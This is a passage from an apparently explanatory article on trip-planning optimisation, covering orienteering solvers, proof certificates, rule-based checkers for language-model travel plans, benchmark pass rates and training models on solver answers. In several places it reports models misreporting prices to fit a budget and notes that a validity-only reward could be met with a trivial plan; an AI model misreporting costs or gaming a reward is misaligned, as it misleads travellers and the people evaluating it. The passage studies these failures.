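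When several visits would fit, the program chooses the one with the highest value of $S_j^2 / \text{Shift}_j$. Starting from an empty day, it picks the museum (12.5), then the garden (16.8), and then the tower (9.5) ahead of the market (8.9). Buijs explains that the score is squared because, with waiting and time windows, the time an insertion takes matters less than the score. For this day, using the plain score instead leads to a different plan, K-M-G, with 115 points. The insertions stop there because the tower would have to come first and would take 105 minutes, and the plan has only 35 minutes to spare.

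The removal step, called the shake, gets the search out of such dead ends. It removes one or more consecutive visits and starts the later ones sooner to close the gap. If it removes the market from K-M-G, the museum visit goes back to 60, and the insertion step with squared scores adds the tower. Each shake starts later in the route and removes one more visit than the last, but the program returns to removing single visits when it finds a better plan or reaches a set maximum. It stops after 150 rounds in a row without improvement. On the four-sight day it would keep shaking long after finding T-M-G, because it has no upper bound to prove that this plan is the best.

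Small implementation details matter too. For each visit, Buijs's pseudocode picks the position with the smallest shift before testing whether that position is feasible. In M-G, the market's smallest shift is 65 minutes, between the museum and the garden, but the traveller would arrive there 15 minutes too late. The program would therefore reject the market, even though it fits before the museum. The worked example in the same thesis avoids this by testing feasibility first.

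*The Multiconstraint Team Orienteering Problem with Multiple Time Windows* (2013) extends the method to places with several opening periods and to further constraints, and adds some randomness to how it builds plans.

### Benchmarks and running times

Researchers compare methods on shared test cases called benchmark instances. Those for the basic problem are travelling salesman problems with a score added to each place and the route limited to half the length of a full tour. For problems with opening hours, the library at Singapore Management University offers cases adapted from Solomon's and Cordeau's vehicle routing data. These cases are useful for comparing programs, but delivery areas are laid out differently from a city like Rome. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Kobeaga and colleagues excluded eight cases from one comparison because the earlier programs had run on wrongly generated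 scores.

The largest case has 7,397 places. With five hours per case, the program found the best score and proved it optimal in 134 of the 135 cases with up to 400 places, but in only 46 of the 123 larger ones. It still produced a plan for every case, while the leading earlier exact program produced none for 51 of the larger ones, mostly because it ran out of memory.

The program found good plans even when it didn't prove them optimal. Kobeaga and colleagues compared it with two leading heuristics on 118 of the larger cases. It found better plans than an evolutionary algorithm, which combines parts of existing routes into new ones, in 109 cases. It found better plans than a large-neighbourhood search, which repeatedly removes part of a route and rebuilds it, in 105. The exact program runs a small version of the evolutionary algorithm internally, so one would expect its plans to be at least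 as good as that algorithm's. The evolutionary algorithm was faster in 114 cases.

Problems with opening hours are harder. Vu and colleagues tested 37 cases, most with 100 places, and the commercial solver proved the best score within an hour for only 5 to 11 of them, depending on which other constraints applied. The drop from 400 places in the basic problem to 100 here is large, although the solvers and constraints differ too much for an exact comparison.

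The width of the time windows matters as much as the number of places. *Learning to Solve Orienteering Problem with Time Windows and Variable Profits* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems where the score grows with the length of the stay. It compared an exact commercial solver, an iterated local search and a learned solver (a neural network trained on thousands of similar problems). The wide windows below are five times as long as the narrow ones.

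| Places | Windows | Exact solver | Local search: gap, time | Learned solver: gap, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | narrow | 0.2 s | 4.34%, 2.1 s | 1.06%, 0.09 s |
| 100 | narrow | 1.0 s | 4.2%, 7.1 s | 1.97%, 0.16 s |
| 500 | narrow | 68 s | 4.98%, 8.8 s | 3.31%, 1.3 s |
| 50 | wide | 1,346 s | 7.82%, 1.3 s | 0.83%, 0.06 s |
| 100 | wide | over 24 hours | unknown | unknown |

The learned solver is fast, though its times don't include training. Much of its accuracy comes from ordinary optimisation. The network chooses the route and makes a first guess at the stays, then a second program calculates the best stays for that route. In the test with 50 places and narrow windows, adding the second program cut the gap from 23.0% to 2.28%. Gao and colleagues prove that the stays are optimal for the chosen route, but a different route might be better.

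For a reference plan, it makes sense to try an exact solver first. With 100 places and narrow time windows, it finished in a second, sooner than the local search. It can often solve a single day with a few dozen sights, and if it finishes, the best score is known. For several days, or for a hundred sights that are open most of the time, it is better to set a time limit, run a good heuristic alongside the solver, and keep the best plan and the lowest upper bound on the score. If all that matters is a good itinerary in a second or two, a heuristic or a learned solver is enough, but neither shows how much better the best plan would be.

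### When the best score is unknown

If the exact solver runs out of time, it is still possible to say something about the gap. Let $B$ be the score of the best plan found and $U$ the upper bound. For a plan that scores $s$, the gap lies between

$$\frac{B - s}{B} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{U - s}{U}$$

Suppose a solver working on the four-sight day had stopped with K-M-G as its best plan and 135 as its bound. Its results would show only that the gap for M-G was between 21.7% and 33.3%, and the true gap is 25%.

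Running the solver longer may not narrow the range much. In the cases that Vu and colleagues' commercial solver hadn't finished after an hour, the best plan it had found was on average between 40% and 59% below the upper bound. Another four hours lowered the bound by less than 2%. A better formulation or a new kind of cut would probably narrow the range more than extra time would.

Many papers report the gap to the best plan anyone has found, which is only a lower bound on the gap to the best possible plan. Gao and colleagues had no optimum for Solomon's cases, so they compared against their own solver's score. They report that a 20-second local search scored 0.59% lower than their solver, but both scores could be well below the best possible. Test cases can also be designed so that the best score is known in advance. For example, if a case allows enough days to visit every place, the best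 score is the sum of all the places' scores.

The same caution applies when a heuristic finds no plan. Guastalla, Aringhieri and Hosteins (2025), in *Heuristic Approaches for a New Variant of the Team Orienteering Problem*, describe a quick procedure for trips with mandatory visits and forbidden combinations. It places the visits with the fewest remaining options first. If one of them no longer fits anywhere, it stops and reports that the trip is infeasible, even though a different earlier choice might have left room. A planner needs an exact method to establish that a traveller's request is impossible.

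### Checking the solver

Exact solvers are large programs and can be wrong. The earlier program that Kobeaga and colleagues used for comparison returned a false optimum for one case with 561 places. They attributed the error to rounding and accepted the program's other results. Most solvers calculate with rounded decimals, so a tiny rounding error can make them discard the branch that contains the best plan.

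It is easy to check that a plan has the score a solver reports, but checking that no plan scores higher requires a record of how the solver reached that conclusion. Some solvers can write this record as a certificate or proof log, which lists the inequalities they derived and the rule that produced each one. A much smaller program then repeats the steps. VeriPB, a checker developed by Stephan Gocht, Jakob Nordström and colleagues, does this for problems with yes-or-no variables. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) introduced the VIPR format for mixed-integer linear programs, which can also contain starting times. Its checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

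For the four-sight day, the main part of such a certificate takes three lines. Let $Z_i = 1 - Y_i$, so that $Z_i$ is 1 if the traveller leaves sight $i$ out. All four sights would take 30 minutes too long, so the ones she leaves out must save at least that much:

$$135Z_M + 85Z_T + 75Z_K + 80Z_G \ge 30$$

Dividing by 135 and rounding every number up gives

$$Z_M + Z_T + Z_K + Z_G \ge 1$$

Rounding up on the left only makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The left side is then a whole number greater than zero, so it is at least 1. Multiplying by 25 and adding $25Z_M + 5Z_T + 15Z_G$, which can't be negative, gives

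$$50Z_M + 30Z_T + 25Z_K + 40Z_G \ge 25$$

The left side is the score the traveller gives up, so she can keep at most 120 of the 145 points. A full certificate would also derive the first line from the travel times and the rules for routes. If she had insisted on all four sights, the second line would prove that no plan exists.

The checker doesn't depend on how the solver found its argument, so it works just as well if a language model wrote the solver's code. But the log for a hard problem can be enormous, and checking it can take longer than solving the problem did.

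A certificate also covers only the formulas the solver received, so if they left out the stays, it would confirm even the impossible 145-point plan.

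## Checking whether a plan can be carried out

A solver produces a plan as a list of places and times, but a language model usually writes a few sentences of prose. Suppose the traveller with the four-sight day asks a chatbot for a plan and gets this reply: "Start at the museum when it opens at ten, go up the tower afterwards, and finish in the garden before heading back to your hotel by three." This is M-T-G, the order that doesn't work, so a useful checker rejects it and gives the reason.

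### From prose to records

The reply first has to be converted into structured data, an ordered list of stops with any times, stays and prices it gives. In this example, the list has three sights, a 10:00 start at the museum and a 15:00 return, and everything else is blank. Ordinary programs handle words like "afterwards" poorly, so researchers either have a language model convert the text or make the planning model fill in a form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to convert the plans in *DeepPlanning*, a set of test trips lasting two to seven days in Chinese cities. In TREK, the planning model submits its plan through a form that requires every time to be a clock time.

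Either choice can distort the result. If the converting model omits the tower, the checker receives M-G, which is feasible, and passes a reply that sends the traveller to the tower when it is closed. A form avoids this, but the score then partly measures how well a model fills in forms. Qi and colleagues, who built TREK, attribute two models' low scores to malformed submissions and runs with no submission. When a model converts the text, a simple safeguard is to search the original reply for every place name in the database and flag any that are missing from the converted list.

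The checker then matches each stop to a record. TREK identifies a hotel or sight by its name and city, and a flight by its number, endpoints and timetable. If any stop has no record, the whole plan fails. Qi and colleagues describe a plan for Istanbul and Thessaloniki in which Amazon's Nova-Pro model chose hotels from the database but added the Hagia Sophia and the White Tower. Both sights are real, but TREK's database is synthetic and contains neither. The failure was fair, because the model was instructed to use only what its search tools returned. In a planner for real travellers, a missing record may mean the database is incomplete, so it would be better to report the stop as unconfirmed.

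Prices and opening hours should also come from the record, even if the plan states them. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes look up a price correctly and then write a different one in the plan, for example 150 yuan instead of 100. If a model wrote a price that was too low, a checker that added up the plan's own figures could miss that the trip was over budget.

### Carrying the times forward

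With the records in place, the checker works through the day in order. In the notation of the trip model, where $W_i$ is the start of visit $i$, $d_i$ the stay, $t_{ij}$ the travel time, and $O_j$ and $C_j$ the ends of the time window, the earliest possible start at the next stop is

$$W_j = \max(O_j,\ W_i + d_i + t_{ij} + b_j)$$

and the plan fails at $j$ if $W_j > C_j$. The extra term $b_j$ is an arrival buffer for queues and security checks. It comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, a set of test trips in five European cities, and is zero in the four-sight day. If the plan gives a later start than $W_j$, the checker uses the plan's time. If it gives an earlier one, the traveller can't get there by then, and that is a fault in itself.

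For M-T-G, the calculation gives:

| Stop | Arrival | Start | Leaves | Latest allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 20 | 60 | 180 | 240 | passes |
| Tower | 205 | 205 | 265 | 90 | 115 minutes late |
| Garden | 305 | 305 | 365 | 300 | 5 minutes late |
| Hotel | 390 | – | – | 360 | 30 minutes late |

The checker's report needs only the first fault:

> Plan fails at the tower. Earliest arrival 12:25, last permitted start 10:30.

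The other two faults follow from the one at the tower. Without the tower visit, the traveller reaches the garden at 210 and the hotel at 295, both on time. A report that listed all three faults might lead someone to move the garden visit unnecessarily. The report should also include faults unrelated to timing, such as an overspent budget or a missing must-see, because fixing the tower visit wouldn't remove them.

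The calculation uses the earliest possible times, and with fixed travel times, starting one visit later never gets the traveller to the next one sooner. So if an order of visits fails, as M-T-G does, no other timing of it could work. But the first fault shows only where the schedule fails, which gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. Dropping the tower leaves M-G, worth 90, while going to the tower first gives T-M-G, worth 120.

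A full checker must test more than arrival times. Wang and colleagues also require a visit to start at one of the venue's bookable times, last a minimum length and end before closing. The checker must also test whether there is room for everyone in the group. One fault that Zhang and colleagues describe is a flight booking for four travellers when only two seats were left.

### How benchmarks write their rules

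TravelPlanner, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 1,225 tasks. According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo first converts each plan into a fixed structure, and scripts then check it. The scripts cover five kinds of personal requirement: total budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. Checking a limit on food spending would require a new script.

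*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the scripts with a small programming language. Its functions return facts about an activity, such as its type, cost or end time, and rules combine these facts. For example, a rule can check a 1,000-yuan limit on meals by adding up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and comparing the total with the limit. This made it possible to check plans against requests written by real people. One set of 1,000 such requests contains about 100 kinds of constraint, 85 of them absent from the computer-generated requests. Somebody still has to write the rules for each request, and those rules may not match what the person making the request meant.

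A plan with no meals also satisfies the rule about meal costs. ChinaTravel therefore has 25 further rules about how trips work, covering meals, rooms, transport, times, distances and sights. GPT-4o working alone satisfied every personal requirement on 70.6% of 300 easier tasks, but none of its plans passed all 25 rules. Shao and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts such as misreporting a cost to fit the budget. One of their measures therefore gives credit for a personal requirement only if the plan passes all 25 rules.

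TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel look up travel times in a table. *CRAFT* (2026) objects that a system can get a perfect score on them without producing a route. This matters little to a tourist if the table is right, but one wrong entry would affect every plan that used it.

TREK tests nine things, including whether the plan covers everything the traveller asked for, stays within budget, respects opening hours and leaves enough time between stops. It also contains 267 impossible tasks, in which a named place or required flight doesn't exist or the budget is too small. For these, the model should refuse and give the right cause, which the checker derives from the records. A refusal that doesn't give a cause scores zero.

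### False passes and false failures

A checker makes a false pass when it accepts a plan that the traveller can't carry out, and a false failure when it rejects one that would have worked. Its rules can cause either error even if the program applies them correctly. For example, T-M-G gets the traveller back ten minutes before her deadline. If the rules added a 15-minute arrival buffer at the museum, she would get back five minutes late, and the checker would reject the best plan of the day. That would be a false failure if the museum queue took ten minutes or less, because she would still get back on time.

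Qi and colleagues found that earlier versions of their own rules could produce both false passes and false failures. One formula required more travel time for 300 kilometres than for longer distances, so a model could pass by leaving the same gap between all its stops, however far apart they were. Another rule would have required every visit to last as long as the database recommended, which would have failed 26% of the timed visits in reference plans that human reviewers had approved. TREK now requires the recommended length or an hour, whichever is shorter. This removes some false failures but allows some false passes, such as a one-hour visit to a museum that takes three hours to see.

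TREK has other weaknesses. It requires at least 45 minutes between any two stops on the same day, even if they are next door, so T-M-G would fail. For disabled travellers, a hotel passes if it has any one item from a list that includes accessible entrances, lifts, adapted bathrooms and Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs but steps at the entrance would pass for a wheelchair user.

TREK's best protection against false failures is a reference answer for each of its 800 tasks, with a plan for the 533 solvable ones and a refusal for the rest. All 800 answers get full marks from the checker, which proves that full marks are possible on every task. Fifteen reviewers, ten of them doctoral researchers and five from the travel industry, also rated the plans for realism, with an average of 4.25 out of 5. Qi and colleagues attribute every lost mark to the model or the software that runs it,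 but that doesn't follow, because a different and equally workable plan could still break the 45-minute rule.

Reference plans also can't reveal false passes, because those plans have no faults. To find false passes, a tester can damage a good plan. Starting from T-M-G, she could swap the first two stops, cut the museum visit to half an hour, rename the garden or understate a price. The checker should reject each damaged plan and identify the right fault. This test takes an afternoon and would have exposed the rule that accepted equal gaps.

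Errors in a benchmark can change its results a great deal. The shopping half of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* compares the model's basket with a reference answer. In March 2026, a leaderboard update corrected some wrong reference answers and changed several tasks. The shopping score of DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning rose from 10.6% to 38.0%, while GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%, narrowing the gap between them from nearly 34 points to about four. Some of this may be due to the changed tasks rather than the corrected answers.

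### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Qi and colleagues decided against asking another language model to judge the itinerary, although that would be much less work. They cited studies in which such judges favoured longer answers, their own answers or whichever answer came first, and gave different scores on different runs. They didn't test a judge on travel plans themselves. Fixed rules at least give the same result every time, and when the result is wrong, someone can find the line of code responsible.

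A judge's mistakes also matter more when most plans are bad. Suppose a judge is right 97% of the time, about as often as the two Gemini models that did best at judging whether trips were possible. If only one plan in ten is feasible, the judge will correctly accept 97 of every 1,000 plans and wrongly accept 27, so more than a fifth of the plans it approves won't work. If six in ten are feasible, only about 2% of the approved plans are bad. A fixed rule for opening hours doesn't make such errors if the data and the conversion are right.

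But rules can't cover everything that makes a day bearable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, tested 18 models in conversations where the traveller's needs and the conditions kept changing. Fixed rules checked times, places and costs. Four models from different companies then went through each itinerary activity by activity, in the role of the traveller, and scored such things as tiredness and comfort from 1 to 5, with the median as the final score. The tested models tended to produce plans that were technically feasible but exhausting. Taking the median limits the influence of one judge with unusual scores, but not of a bias that all four share. The researchers also had people check the judges' reasons in 50 cases, which is more reassuring, though these people had not taken the trips themselves.

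*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine fixed checks to decide whether a group's plan is valid, and a model to judge how well the planner handled the conversation. The judge is instructed not to score anything the rules already cover. The same division could work for a single-traveller planner, with rules for anything that arithmetic or records can settle and a judge for comfort and pace. The judge should not be able to overrule a failed check, because a plan that includes a closed museum can't be carried out, however pleasant the rest of the day is.

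### How often models' plans pass

Researchers usually report the final pass rate, the share of requests for which a plan meets every constraint. GPT-4's rate on TravelPlanner in 2024 was 0.6%. On ChinaTravel's 154 requests from real people, DeepSeek-V3 reached 2.6% working alone and 37.0% when it interpreted the request and a symbolic search built the plan. These figures are now out of date. Cheng and colleagues report that systems with a solver have since passed 97% on TravelPlanner, and models working alone have improved as well.

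The tests from 2026 are harder, and they differ in what a plan must do to pass:

| Test | Trips | What a pass requires | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning, January | 120, each in Chinese and English | 21 checks and every personal request | GPT-5.2, 35.0% |
| WorldTravel, February | 150 | All timing constraints | GPT-5.2, 32.67% |
| GroupTravelBench, May | 650, for groups | Nine checks on transport, lodging, times and costs | All below 12% |
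| TREK, summer | 533 solvable | Every applicable measure, including unstated needs | GPT-5.6, 46.2% |

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary weekend plan would fail, because some of the tasks are made unusually hard and some of the checks cover more than whether a plan can be carried out. WorldTravel makes tickets unavailable until, in many tasks, only one plan still works. Five people with graduate-level education tried 30 of the tasks and succeeded 77.86% of the time. DeepPlanning fails a plan that sends the traveller to the same type of restaurant too often, even though the traveller could follow it. In TREK, 86.3% of GPT-5.6's plans kept to opening hours and left enough time between stops, nearly twice the share that passed every check.

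Results also vary widely by model. Half of the 15 models in TREK were fully right on 6.6% of the solvable tasks or fewer, and one got none fully right. The second-best model, Kimi-K2.5, reached 17.1%. The test left out Anthropic's Claude models because they weren't available where Qi and colleagues ran it.

Scores from early 2026 went out of date within weeks. When Qwen updated the DeepPlanning leaderboard on 3 March, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 61.5% of the travel tasks fully right, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 35.0%. So the January results didn't show a limit on what language models can plan without a solver. The March scores still support checking the plans, since more than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's plans had a fault. Progress is also uneven between tests. In August, *LifePlanner* (2026) reported that strong models passed only about 25% of its harder trip-design tasks, but over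 90% of tasks about finding places. Newer models have come out since and very likely do better.

### Why many constraints lower the pass rate

A model can satisfy almost every constraint and still fail most of the time. If each of $n$ constraints holds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole plan passes with probability

$$p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, a plan passes 60% of the time with ten constraints and 46% with fifteen. To pass 90% of the time with fifteen, a model would have to satisfy each constraint 99.3% of the time.

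*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on TravelPlanner in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. The model satisfied 81.6% of the individual constraints on whether a trip makes practical sense, but only 19.1% of its plans satisfied all of them. That is close to the 19.7% expected from eight independent constraints, each satisfied at that rate. When personal requirements were included, 15.3% of the plans passed.

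But failures are often related, and then the formula can be badly wrong. DeepPlanning sorts its 21 checks into eight groups. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups on average and met all the personal requests in 83.3% of tasks. If these results were independent, its final pass rate would be about 31%, close to the actual 35.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on both averages, at 86.1% and 80.3%, so the same calculation gives 24%. Its actual rate was 61.5%, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. Among plans with at least one failure, Opus 4.6's passed 64% of the groups on average and GPT-5.2's passed 82%. A traveller who wants a plan with no faults would have been much better off with Opus 4.6, despite its lower averages.

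In WorldTravel the pass rate falls faster than the formula predicts. Averaged over ten models, it was 36.3% for trips with six or seven timing constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If each constraint had stayed as easy to meet as in the trips with six or seven, the last figure would have been about 19%. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell later than the average but still dropped from over 40% to 13.5%. The constraints probably get harder to meet as more are added, because each fixed entry time leaves less room for the others, as the early museum does in M-T-G. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that models reach a limit at about ten constraints, but that number may depend more on these trips than on language models in general.

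### What still goes wrong

Models often produce infeasible plans even when the information they need is available. For the 30 WorldTravel trips with the most fixed entry times, Wang and colleagues gave the models every opening time, travel time and bookable slot in a structured list. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for 36.67% of them, the same share as when it had to look everything up. In TREK, the models could use a free tool to look up the exact travel time that the checker would require. Qwen3-Next used it on 95.6% of tasks but still left too little time somewhere in 93.8%.

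Recognising the constraints isn't enough either. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested two models on 50 TravelPlanner requests, giving them feedback from a checker. The small Qwen3-4B identified all the stated constraints in 84% of cases and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 86%, but 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

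The better models now invent places fairly rarely, but how often a model does so is a poor guide to whether its plans work. In TREK, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept to real records in 94.6% of its plans and GPT-5.6 in 94.9%, but only 14.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans had workable times, against 86.3% of GPT-5.6's. When Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common problems also concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping visits or a day that started somewhere other than where the previous day ended.

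Most of GPT-5.6's remaining failures in TREK concern unstated needs, such as an elderly traveller's need for a lift or grab bars. The next most common fault was too little time between stops, which occurred in 13.3% of tasks, so timetables would still need checking even if the model recognised every unstated need.

The number of tests may again explain part of the difficulty. TREK tests each kind of booking in each city separately for each type of traveller. Two grandparents travelling with a small child count as two types, so if they visit two cities, there are eight tests for hotels and sights alone. A model that got each one right 91% of the time would get all eight right 47% of the time, which is about how often GPT-5.6 met all of a traveller's unstated needs.

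## Measuring how far a model's plan is from the best one

Suppose the chatbot tries again and sends the traveller to the market, then the museum, then the garden. This plan, K-M-G, passes every check but scores 115, while the best plan, T-M-G, scores 120. Its optimality gap is 5/120, or 4.2%. A checker gives the same result for M-G, which has a gap of 25%, and for a plan that visits only the market, which has a gap of 79%.

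### Counting the failures

The gap is meaningful only for feasible plans. M-T-G scores 120, the same as the best plan, but nobody can carry it out. Researchers therefore usually average the gap over feasible plans only, which leaves out every request on which the model failed, and these tend to be the hard ones.

Suppose two models answer the same ten requests. Model A produces feasible plans for the four easy requests, each with a gap of 2%, and fails on the six hard ones. Model B matches A on the easy requests and also produces feasible plans for the hard ones, each with a gap of 10%. A's average gap is 2% and B's is 6.8%, so A looks better even though it did not do better on any request.

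One remedy is to count each infeasible plan as scoring zero. If $F$ is the share of requests with a feasible plan and $g$ the average gap over those plans, the model collects on average

$$F\,(1 - g)$$

of the best score. That gives 39% for A and 93% for B. It is a harsh measure, since a plan that gets the traveller back five minutes late counts for nothing, so it makes sense to report $F$ and $g$ as well.

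A few terrible plans can also make the average gap misleading. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), a set of scheduling problems stated in ordinary language, GPT-5.5's feasible schedules had a mean gap of 466.8% but a median of 9.5%. The gap has no upper limit in scheduling because a schedule can take many times longer than the best one, whereas in orienteering it can't exceed 100%.

### Training on a solver's answers

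*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can produce good solutions without writing code or calling a solver. Orienteering is one of its seven problems. Each instance has 10 to 100 places, each with a prize from 1 to 10, and a limit on the distance travelled. The limit is 50% to 70% of the length of a simple tour through every place, so the model usually has to leave some out. There are no visiting times or opening hours, and the route may end anywhere. The prompt lists each place's coordinates, prize and two nearest neighbours.

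The reference scores come from an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't guarantee the best route. The true gaps may therefore be a little larger than reported, although Jiang and colleagues call the algorithm's routes optimal.

They first tried existing models, giving each one a random feasible route as an example and asking for a near-optimal route in the same format. Then they trained a small model of their own in two stages. The last column below is calculated from their results using the formula above.

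| Model | Feasible | Gap over feasible routes | Share of best score, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 55.19% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 70.70% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 34.62% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 43.93% | 4% |
| o1 | 31% | 40.90% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 40.54% | 36% |
| Small model, trained on solver answers | 54% | 2.32% | 53% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 92% | 4.25% | 88% |
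| The same, best of eight answers | 100% | 1.85% | 98% |

Copying the example route would have given a feasible plan every time, so the existing models did worse on feasibility than a model that did only that. GPT-4o-mini's routes were feasible more often than GPT-4o's but collected less, perhaps because they were shorter. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 took almost nine minutes per instance, and o3-mini took nearly two minutes and broke a rule 92% of the time. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

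The small model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, Jiang and colleagues showed it 500,000 instances together with the solver's routes, written out as text. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the successive pieces of the solver's answer and $x$ is the prompt, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

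The model learns to predict each next piece of the solver's answer from the prompt and the answer so far. This training cut the gap to 2.32%, but only 54% of the routes were feasible.

Jiang and colleagues found that most of the infeasible routes were only slightly over the distance limit. They describe the model as over-greedy, breaking the limit a little to collect more prizes. Imprecise copying of the solver's routes might explain this just as well. The limit appears in the training formula only as a number in the prompt, and a route that is slightly too long may differ from the solver's by only one or two places. The best routes also tend to use nearly the whole limit, so a small copying error can easily exceed it. T-M-G, for example, has only ten minutes to spare, while M-G has more than an hour.

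### Rewarding feasible routes

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program grades them. For orienteering, a route earns 0.2 for being readable, 0.1 for starting in the right place, 0.2 for visiting no place twice and 0.5 for staying within the distance limit. A route that meets all these conditions also earns its prize total divided by the reference total. A feasible route that collects 95% of the reference total gets 1.95, while one that is a metre too long but meets the other conditions gets 0.5.

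The model writes eight answers to each instance, and training compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If half the routes in a group are slightly too long, the model becomes less likely to make that error, which it learned in the first stage. This later stage needed at most 3,200 instances.

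Feasibility rose to 92%, but the gap also rose, from 2.32% to 4.25%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra instances that now count towards the average, and they found no notable fall in the share of instances solved to within a given gap. If the model kept its 2.32% gap on the instances it could already solve, its gap on the new ones must have been about 7%. The model also learned to leave more of the distance limit unused, so it probably missed a few prizes.

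The best result came from having the model write eight different routes and a program keep the highest-scoring feasible one. This gave a feasible route for every instance, with an average gap of 1.85%. It is already a simple hybrid system, because something other than the model has to check the routes and add up their prizes.

Extra answers help most on large instances. With 70 to 100 places, 77% of instances had a feasible route after one answer, 91% after two and 98% after four. The reported gap rose from 2.31% with two answers to 2.86% with four. Having more answers to choose from shouldn't make the chosen routes worse, so the gap probably rose because harder instances had again joined the average. With 64 answers, the gap was 0.98%.

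### Against older heuristics and specialised solvers

Jiang and colleagues also ran Tsiligirides's heuristic from 1984, with 1,280 sampled routes per instance, and an ant colony method, which builds many random routes and favours the journeys that appeared in good ones. These are the average gaps:

| Places | Tsiligirides | Ant colony | Trained model, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 | 3.85% | 3.49% | 1.47% |
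| 40–60 | 9.54% | 6.24% | 2.04% |
| 70–100 | 13.80% | 7.95% | 2.10% |

The trained model clearly beats the 1984 heuristic, and its lead grows with the number of places, but a heuristic that old is a weak baseline. In a separate comparison, the evolutionary algorithm that supplied the training answers had a gap of 1.60%, slightly better than the model's 1.85%. It presumably fell short of its own reference scores because it had less time than when it produced them. Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, had a gap of 21.96% when stopped after about 11 seconds. That result is weak evidence about exact methods in general, because the specialised program of Kobeaga and colleagues proved the best score in all but one of its cases with up to 400 places, although it was allowed hours.

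So the model performed almost as well as its teacher, but training such a model requires having the teacher first. Jiang and colleagues argue that the model is easier to use because it accepts ordinary language. This is only partly true for orienteering, because the prompt still lists coordinates and a prize for every place, and somebody has to turn a traveller's wishes into those prizes.

The training carries over to maps with different layouts. When the places were clustered, as sights in a city often are, the gap was 1.89%. Adding opening hours would be a much bigger change. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists unfamiliar combinations of constraints among the remaining weaknesses of neural-network solvers.

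In *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization* (September 2026), Yan, Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model that also receives a picture of the map. After training on solver answers, 63% of its orienteering routes were feasible, with a gap of 1.67%. Reinforcement learning raised feasibility to 97% and the gap to 2.12%. Taking the best of eight answers gave 100% feasibility and a gap of about 1.1%.

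The breakdown by size shows why failures need to be reported too. On instances with 10 to 30 places, the model with pictures has an average gap of 0.59%, against 1.47% for the text-only model. But it got within 10% of the best score on 92 of the 100 instances, while the text-only model did so on 99. If the other eight routes had all been feasible, they alone would have raised the average gap to at least 0.8%. So at least some of them were almost certainly infeasible, and the lower average doesn't show that the pictures helped.

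### What the reward pays for

A checker's verdict is cheaper to obtain than a solver's score, so it is tempting to train on the verdict alone. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, compared the two on ten hard optimisation problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Their main reward gives a valid answer the ratio of its quality to that of a heuristic solver's answer, and an invalid one −1.5. Another version pays the same for every valid answer. They count invalid answers as zero when they average quality, so dividing by the share of valid answers gives a rough figure for the quality of the valid ones:

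| Model | Valid | Quality, failures as zero | Quality of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.6% | 14.6% | 49% |
| Trained on good example answers | 56.8% | 43.0% | 76% |
| Rewarded for validity only | 86.6% | 17.8% | 21% |
| Rewarded for quality | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, for comparison | 91.5% | 76.9% | 84% |

Training that rewarded only validity produced plans that were usually valid but mostly poor. For the day with four sights, a model trained this way could earn the full reward with a plan that only visited the market and returned to the hotel.

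Grading by quality worked much better. The last column shows that the trained model's valid answers were about as good as the untrained model's, though there were three times as many of them and they presumably included harder cases. This suggests a more modest conclusion than that of Li and colleagues, who say the model has learned to optimise. On route problems, its answers were valid 98.2% of the time but reached only 28.9% of the heuristic's quality.

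Training on examples had the opposite effect. The answers were better but often broke the rules, as in the first stage of Jiang and colleagues' training. Jiang and colleagues used examples first and then rewards, and had 500,000 solver answers for each problem, while Li and colleagues had 10,000 examples in total for their ten problems. These differences probably explain much of the gap in quality between the two trained models.

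### Extra distance in Philadelphia

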